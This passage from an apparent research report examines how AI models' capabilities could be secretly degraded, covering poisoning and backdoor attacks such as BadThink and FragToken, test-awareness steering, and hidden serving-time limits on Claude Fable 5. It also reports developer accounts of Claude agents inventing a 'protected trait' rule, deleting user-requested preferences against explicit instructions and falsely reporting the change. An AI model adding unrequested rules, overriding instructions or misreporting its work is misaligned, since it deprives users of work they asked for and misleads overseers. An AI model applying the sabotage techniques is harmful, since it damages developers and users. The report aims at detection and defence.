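An error at one step can lead to errors at later steps, but agents also repair some of their mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answered without reasoning first. When Qwen3 reasoned first, it was still fairly accurate at its hundredth turn. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

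A saboteur could also target an agent's ability to recover from errors. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs half of those errors. Only 0.5% of its steps then ruin the task, and its horizon is about 138 steps. If someone removed its habit of checking its work, the horizon would fall to 69 steps. The agent would still get 99% of its steps right at the first attempt, so a test of single steps would show no change.

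Two attacks come close to separating agency from ordinary ability. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, poisoned agents that write code, operate a computer or shop online. When a trigger appeared, the agents got stuck in a loop or repeated the same actions. Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *BadReasoner*, describe an earlier attack that lowers a reasoning model's performance by making it answer without reasoning when it meets a trigger. But both attacks are backdoors, which work only when triggered, so they don't show that a model could lose its persistence everywhere and still do well on general benchmarks.

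### What agent benchmarks leave out

Developers also measure agency with benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes real software faults, and Terminal-Bench, where it works through a computer's command line. Most of these benchmarks mark each attempt as a pass or a fail, which can hide a loss of quality. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity, such as running time, but report only whether it meets a threshold. On one task, three models passed every time, but one typically made the program 10.9 times faster and the other two only 1.3 times faster. Sabotage that reduced an agent's typical speedup from 10.9 times to 1.3 times would therefore leave its score on that task unchanged.

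Outsiders often cannot compare a new model with an old one. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents that companies publish alongside new models, from seven AI labs. Only about a third of the agent results in a card were comparable with those for the same lab's previous flagship, because the labs had changed the benchmark, its version, the selection of tasks or the software around the model. A developer can compare models more easily by keeping a trusted earlier version as a reference model and running both on the same long tasks under the same conditions.

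### Situational awareness

In 2024, Laine and colleagues built the Situational Awareness Dataset, a test of more than 13,000 questions. Some questions asked a model to predict its own behaviour or recognise its own writing, and others asked whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. Scores on general knowledge only partly predicted scores on this dataset, so situational awareness and general knowledge can at least vary separately.

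Some later research on test awareness examines the model's internal activity as well as its answers, including *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). The second paper measures test awareness in two ways. It looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates test prompts from other prompts, and it scores how far the model says in its output that it is in a test. The two measures do not necessarily rise and fall together, because a model may represent internally that it is in a test without mentioning it.

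The same paper then tested steering, which changes the internal activity directly. Steering towards the test side of the pattern made Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models mention testing more often, though the size of the effect depended on the model. Very strong steering could degrade overall performance. Supervised fine-tuning seemed central to forming the pattern, which suggests that an insider with access to fine-tuning data would be well placed to alter it.

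However, a saboteur could lower test awareness, rather than raise it, without changing this score much, because most of the models hardly ever mentioned testing before steering and already scored close to zero. The internal measure has more room to fall, but it relies on a pattern learned from the original model that may not carry over to an altered one. If the signal disappeared, the model might have lost its awareness, or it might just represent the same fact differently.

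A developer might welcome even a clear drop in situational awareness and not ask what caused it. Safety researchers worry that a model may behave better when it detects a test, which would make the results misleading. A new version that rarely detected tests would therefore seem easier to evaluate.

The developer would be right in some cases, but the same damage could also make a model worse at its job. An agent that can't tell a practice database from a live one may delete real records, and a model that misjudges its limits may attempt work it should hand to a person. Few benchmarks of coding or general knowledge would reveal this, so a developer would need to test several kinds of self-knowledge separately, including practical kinds such as which tools the model has, and compare the answers with those of a reference model. Deliberate safety training might explain a drop in awareness of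 tests alone, but if knowledge of tools and limits fell too, it would be hard to call the change an improvement.

### How cleanly can one ability be removed?

Researchers who want to keep dangerous knowledge out of models have much the same technical problem as a saboteur, since both want to remove one ability and keep related ones. One common method is to filter the training data before pre-training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tries to remove medical ability while preserving biology. It filters individual tokens because models can learn an ability from short passages in documents that are mostly about something else, and deleting all of those documents would remove a lot of useful text.

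Filtering training data seems to work better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments by Rathi and Radford on GPT-2 models with up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more as the models grew. It also reports that restoring the lost ability takes far more computing power after filtering than after other removal methods. Both effects help a developer who removes an ability on purpose, but they would also help a saboteur who could secretly delete training data. The models were small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in larger ones.

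Removing one ability rarely leaves all the others intact. *DETER* (2026) explains that the documents which teach an unwanted ability also teach abilities worth keeping, so removing more of them weakens both. Its alternative is closer to unlearning, which means training a model to become worse at something. Training starts normally, then at regular intervals includes a few steps that use documents on the unwanted subject to suppress the ability. The paper measures how well the suppression withstands later fine-tuning and how much of the other abilities survives. A saboteur would need control of the training program to do the same, so the method would suit an insider.

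These experiments remove knowledge of a subject, which is easier to locate in a dataset than agency. Planning, keeping track of a goal and recovering from mistakes probably draw on many kinds of text. Post-training data is a narrower target, because a company may keep its examples of successful tool use in one place, where an insider could delete the best of them. Text about language models and how people test them is also fairly easy to find, so situational awareness might be easier to filter out than agency. The medical experiments make both possibilities plausible but don't test either.

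Imprecise removal helps defenders because an attack that also harms related abilities may lower scores on a benchmark that wasn't designed to test the targeted one. A saboteur could reduce these side effects by removing less, but would then do less of the intended damage.

### Efficiency

A language model writes one token at a time, so longer output takes more time and computing power. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of making output needlessly long. In overthinking, the model stays on the task and stops normally but writes much more than it needs to. In unbounded drift, the model strays from the task and may repeat itself without stopping. Overthinking is better suited to secret sabotage because the model's answers can look normal.

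In an early experiment, Gao and colleagues spent less than a dollar fine-tuning GPT-4o to give extremely long answers to certain prompts. They used OpenAI's public service and ten training examples, one of which contained an extremely long, repetitive answer. When told to repeat something a certain number of times, the model wrote 16,384 tokens, the maximum, compared with about 490 after fine-tuning on ten clean examples. On two sets of ordinary prompts, the attacked model's quality scores did not change, and its answers were about as long as before.

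Later attacks lengthened the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) poisoned fine-tuning data so that a certain phrase triggered overthinking. In a model with 14 billion weights, the reasoning became 17 times longer on MATH-500, a set of difficult maths problems, and 55 times longer on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while accuracy stayed the same. However, some smaller models became much less accurate when the phrase appeared. For one with 1.5 billion weights, the paper reports changes in accuracy of −37% on MATH-500 and −82% on GSM8K, so its claim that the attack preserves correct answers holds only for some models.

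These attacks cost the owner money only when a request triggers them, so ordinary requests dilute the damage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FragToken*, found a way to make almost every request more expensive, which fits the definition of sabotage much better. They exploit the fact that a model normally writes a common word as one token but can also build it from several shorter ones. The user sees the same text, but the model takes more steps to produce it.

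The first attempt trained a model on text split into tokens as finely as possible. The model used about four times as many tokens, but its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.9% to 72.4%. A milder version, tested on four models, used between 2 and 2.5 times as many tokens as the same text normally needs. In Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy fell only to 80.4%, although the GSM8K score dropped from 84.5% to 78.5%. On 50 ordinary prompts, this model took 2.44 times as long to answer, even though the visible text was 10% shorter.

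Wang and colleagues also tried five existing detection methods, which look for odd prompts and repetitive output. Together these flagged 18% of the sabotaged model's exchanges and 22% of the original's, so they could not tell the two models apart. A much simpler check should work. The developer can divide the number of tokens the model generated by the number the finished text would normally need. This ratio was about 1 for the original models and about 2 or more for the sabotaged ones. Wang and colleagues used it to measure the strength of their attack but did not test it as a detection method.

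### Why cost per solved task matters

Accuracy scores can miss these attacks because they count only whether the answer is right. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, warn that a monitor of answer quality may not notice an attack that mainly increases the work behind each answer. A better measure divides cost by success:

cost per solved task = average cost of an attempt / share of attempts that succeed

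*Efficient Agents* (2025) uses this ratio and calls it "cost-of-pass". *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) uses a version that divides all tokens used, including those used on failures, by the number of tasks solved.

The *BadReasoner* experiments show the difference between the two kinds of score. Yi and colleagues planted a backdoor that lengthens reasoning by an adjustable amount and compared the poisoned models with versions fine-tuned on clean data. At the stronger setting, QwQ-32B answered 88% of GSM8K problems correctly with or without the poison, but its average reasoning grew from 145 to 424 tokens, and the tokens used per correct answer rose from 165 to about 482. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose from 50% to 78%, while the tokens used per correct answer rose from 546 to 1,142. The poisoned model looks better on accuracy alone, and it might be better for an owner willing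 to pay for the extra reasoning.

A high running cost does not prove sabotage, because healthy models differ widely in efficiency. Dong and colleagues found that six agents with statistically indistinguishable scores on Terminal-Bench differed by a factor of 7.3 in the tokens they typically used per attempt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that cost also depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The developer should therefore compare a suspect model with its own reference version, on the same tasks and in the same scaffold. The comparison should use tokens or computing time instead of money, because a change in prices could hide a change in the model.

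Developers can also limit how many tokens a model generates. Gu and colleagues point out that only a limit enforced by the serving system guarantees a maximum, since a model may not follow an instruction to be brief. Such a limit would stop runaway output, but a model that used twice as many tokens as before would usually stay under it. On the hardest problems, the extra tokens could push the model over the limit before it reached an answer, which would also lower accuracy.

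## Has anyone deliberately degraded a model?

The best-documented case is from June 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made its own Claude Fable 5 worse at answering requests about building advanced AI, without telling users when this happened. It gave up the secrecy within days. There is much less evidence about attackers. An intern disrupted model training at ByteDance in 2024, and activists have published corrupted text for AI companies to collect, with no publicly known effect on any model. In November 2026 several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their projects, but their evidence doesn't establish intent. No state is publicly known to have degraded a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time.

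### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Rumours had spread on Chinese social media that the intern disrupted a cluster of about 8,000 graphics processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

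It is uncertain how much damage was done, since ByteDance had an obvious interest in playing it down and the rumours were anonymous. The sum in the lawsuit is what the company asked for, not a measured loss.

The case supports Banerjee and Aarne's concern about insiders, because an intern with ordinary access apparently did what an outsider would have found very hard. But it may not be model sabotage in their sense, because they put attacks that merely slow a company's work in a separate category. ByteDance says the intern disrupted training, and there is no public evidence that this produced a worse model that went into use.

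ByteDance made its announcement about two months after the dismissal, and only once the rumours had spread. That fits Banerjee's suspicion that victims prefer to keep quiet about sabotage.

### Poisoning the web as a protest

Some activists say openly that they want to make AI models worse. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes an online movement that aims to feed future models false, misleading or corrupted material until they are too unreliable to trust. One project, Poison Fountain, appeared in January 2026. It offers website owners faulty material, including computer code with subtle errors, to serve to the crawlers that collect training data.

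Subtly faulty code is a better poison than gibberish because it looks like ordinary code, so a filter that removes random characters or repetitive pages would let it through. But the web is already full of accidentally buggy code, and models learn to program in spite of it. Developers can also run code and discard what fails, and they use automatic checks in post-training to reward code that works.

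Dilution is a problem for these campaigns, as it was for the Pravda network. A few hundred documents may be enough to plant a backdoor, but the activists' material has to outweigh a great deal of correct code.

There seems to be no public measurement showing that any of these campaigns made a released model worse. Measuring this from outside the company would be difficult because the activists don't know which of their pages it used and have no copy of the model trained without them. They could plant a unique false statement in the poisoned pages and later ask new models about it. A model that repeated the statement would almost certainly have been trained on the pages, but this wouldn't show that the pages had reduced its abilities.

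### Answers that harm a copycat

A company could also poison a rival's model that is trained on the outputs of its own. This kind of training, called distillation, is often a cheap way to acquire some of the original model's abilities, and AI companies usually forbid competitors to do it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists distillation attempts among the activities that its classifiers (programs that sort requests by type) are meant to detect.

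Blocking a suspected copier harms nobody's model. A harsher approach is to give answers that look normal to a reader but teach a copying model badly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed such a method in 2025, called antidistillation sampling. A language model normally picks each token according to the probability p that it has assigned to it. The method changes the choice so that the chance of picking a token is proportional to

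exp(log p / T + λ × Δ)

T controls how random the choice is. Δ is an estimate of how much a copying model's error would rise if it trained on that token, and λ sets how much weight the estimate gets. At λ = 0 the model answers normally. As λ rises, the answers become worse training material, but the model also picks more low-probability tokens, so the quality of its answers gets worse too. The company can't see the rival's model, so it has to calculate Δ using a substitute model.

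Altering a model's answers to hinder rivals that train on them resembles Operation Merlin, in which the CIA gave Iran flawed weapon designs, except that the rivals take the answers without permission. In laboratory experiments, models learned less from the altered answers. A rival could reduce the damage by checking answers before training on them, especially in mathematics and programming.

### Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

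Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They have the same weights, but Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. When a Fable 5 user asks about certain subjects in biology or cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Anthropic originally chose a different safeguard for requests about frontier AI development, such as building a pre-training system or designing AI chips. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted the passage from the first version of the system card. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would "limit effectiveness" and the user would not see that it had done so. The passage names three methods:

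- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction that the user can't see.
- **Steering vectors** change the model's internal activity while it is working.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of weights that can change how the model behaves while nearly all of the original weights stay as they were.

Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It also had a commercial interest in hindering competitors, and its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Either motive would lead to the same policy, so we can't tell from the policy which mattered more.

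All three methods can work while the model is running, so a checksum of the main weights would have matched, as would any record of how Anthropic trained them. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* uses this case to argue that rules about training can't guarantee how a model will behave in use, and that companies should also give guarantees about the serving stage. That argument seems right, and it applies equally to an attacker who gets into the serving system.

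The limits became known because Anthropic had described them on page 13 of the system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Nobody outside the company had discovered them by testing the model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that the limits would hinder academic research without researchers knowing.

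Testers would have had trouble finding the limits by chance. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of use. If that means 0.03% of requests, the chance that a random sample of n requests includes at least one affected request is

1 − 0.9997^n

A tester who sent 1,000 requests would have about a 26% chance of receiving at least one degraded answer, and would need to send about 10,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, one poor answer among 10,000 would look like an ordinary mistake. Someone who already suspected that the model was limited on AI research could detect it much more easily by asking only about AI research and comparing the answers with those of Mythos 5 or an older model.

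There is no public figure for how much worse the affected answers were. Anthropic gives one hint about the method in the revised system card, where it reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The launched version caused no increase in apparent distress, but this doesn't show how much worse the model's answers became.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. In a statement to the magazine Wired, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it apologised and said "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic explained that making a visible safeguard robust takes time because users can probe it for weaknesses. It said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false alarms. This is a real engineering advantage, but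 it comes from keeping users from finding out what the safeguard does.

Under the new policy, Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests in Anthropic's apps and the user sees a notice. Outside developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they arrange for another model to answer. Users still get less help with frontier AI development than Fable 5 could give, but they now know when it happens. They can also measure the effect of this kind of switch. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Anthropic recorded that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8, whereas with a hidden limit an outsider would have seen only the lower score.

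Whether the original policy was sabotage depends on whose interests count. Anthropic was entitled to decide what its own product would do, and it hadn't damaged anyone else's model. From the user's side, though, Anthropic had deliberately made the model worse and concealed this each time it happened. Technically, the limit was closer to a backdoor than to general sabotage, because the model worked normally until a request involved a particular subject.

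### What Anthropic trained out of version 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It acknowledges that it used training to restrict some of their abilities that could speed up AI development, according to Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*. Anthropic says ordinary programming is unaffected. The limit is in the weights, so it applies whenever the models run and doesn't depend on a classifier to recognise a forbidden request.

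*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, notes that the early version METR evaluated before release was stronger at AI research and development than the one Anthropic released. This is the strongest sign that the released model lost some capability. One would expect the training limits to have this effect, although other changes between the two versions may have contributed.

Someone who compared Mythos 5.2 only with earlier releases would have seen an improvement. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2's score on Anthropic's general capability index also rose. An attacker who reduced one ability in a new model could hide the loss in the same way, since each generation is usually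 better than the last. To detect the loss, the developer would need to compare the model with an undamaged version of it.

Anthropic also doesn't seem to have reduced the model's awareness of tests. Both 5.2 models more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

thezvi suggests another motive for the training limits. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI systems that double the pace of its own AI progress, and crossing it brings extra obligations. The system card's estimate for the pace was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated fits gave 2 or more. thezvi thinks it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model to stay below 2.

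This is speculation, and what happened next counts against it. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share listing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Weakening Mythos 5.2 to avoid the threshold would therefore have gained it only one day. Anthropic's publicly stated reason, to limit how far the model could speed up AI development, explains the same facts.

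Kowalski (2026) notes in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that the system card also reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. That rate is strikingly high for a model that scored so well elsewhere. The training limits could have caused it, but so could a general tendency to give up early. Running the same tests on the early version and on Opus 5.5, which did not have these limits, would help distinguish the two explanations.

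### The accusations of November 2026

Two weeks after the release of version 5.2, developers began to claim that Claude was sabotaging their work. They meant that the model was damaging its users' projects, whereas this report is about damage to a model's own capabilities. But several of the projects were AI models, so if Claude had damaged them on purpose, it would have been sabotage in both senses.

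MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude sabotages AI research after viral claims* (2026) traces the dispute to a 24 November post by Pietro Schirano, an AI developer. He wrote that Claude models try to sabotage research "at every stage", and the post drew nearly 3 million views. He had built a tool that sends his work to other companies' models.

Three days later Astropulse, a developer who makes models that draw pixel art, published a comparison of two models he had built. The one built with Claude still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Google's Gemini Neon produced clean images after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored his instructions, slowed down training and given the model too few high-resolution examples. He then had Neon audit his other projects, and reported that removing Claude's changes made one part of his software run 1.6 times faster.

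These results suggest that Claude did poor work for him, but they are weak evidence that it did so deliberately. A training step can process 32 images or 256, so the number of steps alone doesn't show how much data each model had processed. He also published only one model from each assistant, and two attempts by the same assistant can differ a lot. A fairer test would give Claude and Neon the same instructions, data and starting code, and repeat the task several times with each.

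Jake Kozloski, who runs a matchmaking company called Keeper, published more detailed evidence. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) gives his account of what happened:

- **15 and 20 October.** An engineer told Claude to test every preference that members had listed about looks, including skin tone. Keeper's head of machine learning said to keep them all unless they reduced accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, helper agents working for Claude had labelled ethnicity a "protected trait", set it aside, and then done the same with skin tone.
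- **22 October.** Claude told the engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later a reviewing agent said that a human should decide, but the agent that was fixing the code deleted them anyway. Claude reported the change as part of a repair.
- **19 November.** Claude drafted a message saying that every preference was included. Eleven minutes later it noted that one in seven of the members it had sampled had no usable preferences about looks.
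- **20 November.** Another agent applied the rule about skin tone to a new task.

Keeper says about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. In nearly a quarter of these cases, the code also discarded an unrelated preference, such as blue eyes, because it was in the same entry as skin tone.

If the account is accurate, Claude went against explicit instructions and gave its users false reports about what it had done, which is a serious failure whatever caused it. But Kozloski chose and redacted the exhibits, and Neon summarised the timeline, so outsiders are seeing one party's selection of the evidence. Some details also fit badly with a hidden plan to damage the product. The agents wrote down their reason for removing the preferences. The same rule also removed preferences about features the system didn't track, such as freckles, which looks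 more like careless tidying than ideology. Opus 5.5 also appears in the record of the change, and Anthropic says that model did not receive the training limits of version 5.2.

### Anthropic's answer

Edwin Arbus, who works in communications at Anthropic, replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He admitted that Anthropic had limited some AI research on Fable 5 for two days in June and called this a mistake. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that he also said Anthropic no longer reduces the quality of answers about AI research while a model is running. He said the training changes in Fable 5.2 make the model less capable at some AI research but do not make it secretly damage anyone's work.

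Arbus attributed the behaviour users had described to overcaution. He said that in long tasks Claude sometimes holds too firmly to rules it has made up itself. He said Anthropic also sees this in its own work, in subjects other than machine learning, and in models without the training changes, such as Opus 5.5.

The explanation fits Keeper's timeline rather well. One agent invented a rule, others adopted it, and it persisted despite a direct instruction against it. The explanation fits Astropulse's complaint less well, because no obvious principle of caution would lead a model to leave out high-resolution images. Bad engineering could explain that, as could a serving fault like those that have accidentally made Claude worse in the past.

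Anthropic is an interested party, and it had hidden a limit from users five months earlier. However, it had described that limit in its own system card, which is some reason to think it would have disclosed another. The denial also doesn't rule out an accidental effect, since Anthropic could truthfully say that it never trained Claude to sabotage anything even if its training had unintentionally made sabotage-like behaviour more common.

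Outsiders could test the competing explanations by giving Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 two matched sets of tasks, one in AI research and one in ordinary programming of similar difficulty:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only Fable 5.2 does badly, and only on AI research | The training limits that Anthropic disclosed |
| Both models do badly on both sets, and add rules that nobody asked for | Overcaution |
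| Both models do badly, but only on AI research | A limit that Anthropic has not disclosed, or a weakness that they share |

None of these results would reveal intent by itself, but they would show which claims were worth investigating.

### Why an apology or an audit proves little

Schirano said that when he confronted Claude, it called the problem a mistake and gave no further explanation. Users often treat such replies as confessions. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, objects that chatbots nearly always apologise when a user accuses them, even if their original choice was right. Clubic's *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?* links this to AI models' tendency to agree with their users.

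A model asked why it did something writes a plausible answer, but it may have no reliable access to what caused the choice, particularly if a separate agent made it. A simple check would be to accuse the model of sabotaging work that is known to be sound. If it apologises for that too, its apology for the suspect work has almost no value as evidence, and a denial would deserve the same scepticism.

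The audits have a similar weakness. Kozloski said he simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, so the request specified both the suspect and the offence. Almost any large codebase contains mistakes, odd decisions and unused parts, and an auditor looking for sabotage can describe many of them that way.

The value of such a report depends on how often the auditor would make it about innocent code:

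odds of sabotage after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if there was sabotage / chance of the report if there was none)

Suppose the chance of sabotage was 5% before the audit, and the auditor reports sabotage in 90% of sabotaged codebases. If it also reports sabotage in 60% of codebases with only ordinary faults, a report of sabotage raises the chance to about 7%. If it does so in only 5% of them, a report raises the chance to about 49%. These figures are invented, but they show that an audit means little until someone has measured the auditor's false alarm rate.

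In a better audit, the auditor would list the faults in unlabeled code from Claude, other models and human programmers, without being told to look for sabotage. If Claude's faults were more frequent, more damaging and concentrated in work that competes with Anthropic, that would be evidence of something other than ordinary error. It would not establish whether Anthropic intended it. Training records or internal messages would be much better evidence of intent, but outsiders don't have access to them.

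### No known attack by a state

Stuxnet and Operation Merlin are the closest precedents for sabotage by a state, but neither involved an AI model. Russia's Pravda network is the nearest thing to a known state-aligned attempt to influence frontier models, but it tries to spread propaganda, which would be subversion rather than sabotage.

Frontier models could be vulnerable to sabotage even though no cases are known. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state attacker would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not think such attackers were prioritizing this. The estimate doesn't directly apply to sabotage, which requires the ability to change the weights, the data or the serving system, whereas stealing the weights requires only the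 ability to copy them. But the weights are closely guarded, so an intruder who managed to copy them might also be close to being able to alter them.

An attack could also have gone unnoticed or unreported. If a foreign government had damaged a company's model, the company would have stronger reasons than ByteDance had to stay silent. The news would worry its customers, and its own government might ask it not to disclose the attack.

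## Would sabotage show during training, and could its source be found?

A company that suspected damage to its model would start with the records of the training run. These should expose most tampering with finished weights, if someone checks them. They are much less useful if the training data was poisoned from the start, because the company would have no undamaged version of the model to compare with.

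### What engineers watch during a run

Besides the validation loss, engineers track the training loss, the model's error on the text it is currently learning from. Comparing the two can help distinguish a change in the data from damage to the model. Marin, an open project that publishes its training records, saw an example while finishing a model with 32 billion weights. The training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, but the validation loss did not change. Damage to the model should have affected both. The team concluded that the text had changed, and blamed a poor shuffling method that put related documents into the same batches.

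They also watch the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change as each weight changed. A very large gradient can mean that the next training step will change the model too much. In Marin's run, the gradient's size was usually about 0.2, and much larger values often came just before a spike in the loss. The team limited the size of the gradient, then the size of each update to the weights, and then skipped suspicious updates. This reduced the spikes but didn't stop them. After 80,000 steps, the team went back to a saved checkpoint and added QK-norm, a stabilising technique of the kind that Zhang and colleagues' fragile models lacked. The spikes disappeared, and the loss recovered from the change within about 10 billion tokens.

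Nobody attacked that run, but sabotage could go unnoticed in one like it, because a deliberate spike might look much like an ordinary one. Marin's engineers had tolerated many spikes because the loss recovered quickly each time. But even an ordinary spike can do lasting damage. *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained a model with 111 million weights five times at each setting. The final loss hardly varied between repeats, except when the learning rate was held constant at the highest value tested. In those runs the loss sometimes spiked, and models that didn't recover well enough finished significantly worse.

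Loss can also look normal while a model learns more slowly than it should. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how the company trained SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights. For two days the engineers saw no sign of a problem in the logs. But they also ran benchmarks on the checkpoints and compared the scores with those of SmolLM2, an older model with 1.7 billion weights, at the same stage of its training. After about a trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse than SmolLM2 had, despite its larger size and better data. Its loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, but too slowly. Without the older model's checkpoints, the team might have noticed the problem much later.

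A developer can also predict the final loss from small runs and check whether the large run matches. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that a forecast registered in advance, made with 300 times less computing power than the full run, came within 0.2% of the final loss of a model with 25 billion weights. On a loss of 2.3, an error of 0.2% is about 0.005. Some forecasting methods are less accurate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the best-known formula does not predict larger runs very well, and that it gets worse as the gap in computing power grows.

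A run that matches its forecast could still have been sabotaged, if it would otherwise have beaten the forecast. Marin preregistered a loss of 2.252 for another run, with 129 billion weights, and the run then did better than that (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). If someone had removed only the unexpected improvement, the run would have matched its forecast and looked like a success.

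### How much is a loss of 0.01 worth?

The best-known formula for predicting loss is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the results of many training runs.

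Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to more than 400 runs in 2022, and it became known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they trained. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and got different constants. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the published constants contained rounding errors.

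Suppose that sabotage raises the loss of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens by 0.01. Let T be B/D^b, the part of the loss that comes from limited data. A smaller clean dataset, D′, would do the same harm if it raised this part to T + 0.01, so

D′/D = (T / (T + 0.01))^(1/b)

| Constants | B | b | T at 15 trillion tokens | Equivalent clean data | Share of data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.084 | 10.0 trillion | 33% |
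| 2022, before rounding | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.072 | 9.5 trillion | 37% |
| 2024 re-estimate | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.032 | 7.1 trillion | 53% |

A 0.01 rise in loss is therefore equivalent to removing a third of the data under the published 2022 constants and more than half under the 2024 ones. In the 2024 fit, extra data lowers the loss less at this scale, so more data must be removed to raise it by 0.01. Neither figure is very reliable, because both fits are based on runs of at most 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the amount in the example.

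If losing half the data raises the loss by only 0.01, the model is only slightly worse, and users might hardly notice. But the compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the saboteur would have wasted between a third and a half of the developer's computing budget.

The developer might not be able to tell such a rise from chance. Repeating a run with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data, slightly changes the final loss. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), two runs of the same model with 191 million weights finished with losses of 2.6234 and 2.6144, a gap of 0.009 without any sabotage. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 for a model with 300 million weights and only 200 million training tokens. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found a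 smaller standard deviation, 0.0027, for a model with 50 million weights and 6 billion tokens.

The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times that of a single run. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.0027, a gap of 0.01 between two runs is 2.6 standard deviations and would rarely arise by chance. If the single-run standard deviation is 0.008, the same gap is less than one standard deviation and would be common.

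Larger models may vary less. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on three separately sampled datasets and found a standard deviation between 0.0002 and 0.0032, depending on training settings. But three runs give only a rough estimate, and frontier models are far larger. *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of 50 runs of models with up to 410 million weights, found that training was highly consistent across seeds but a few runs were outliers. A company that trains its flagship model only once can't easily tell whether that run was an outlier.

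### Does tampering with weights stand out?

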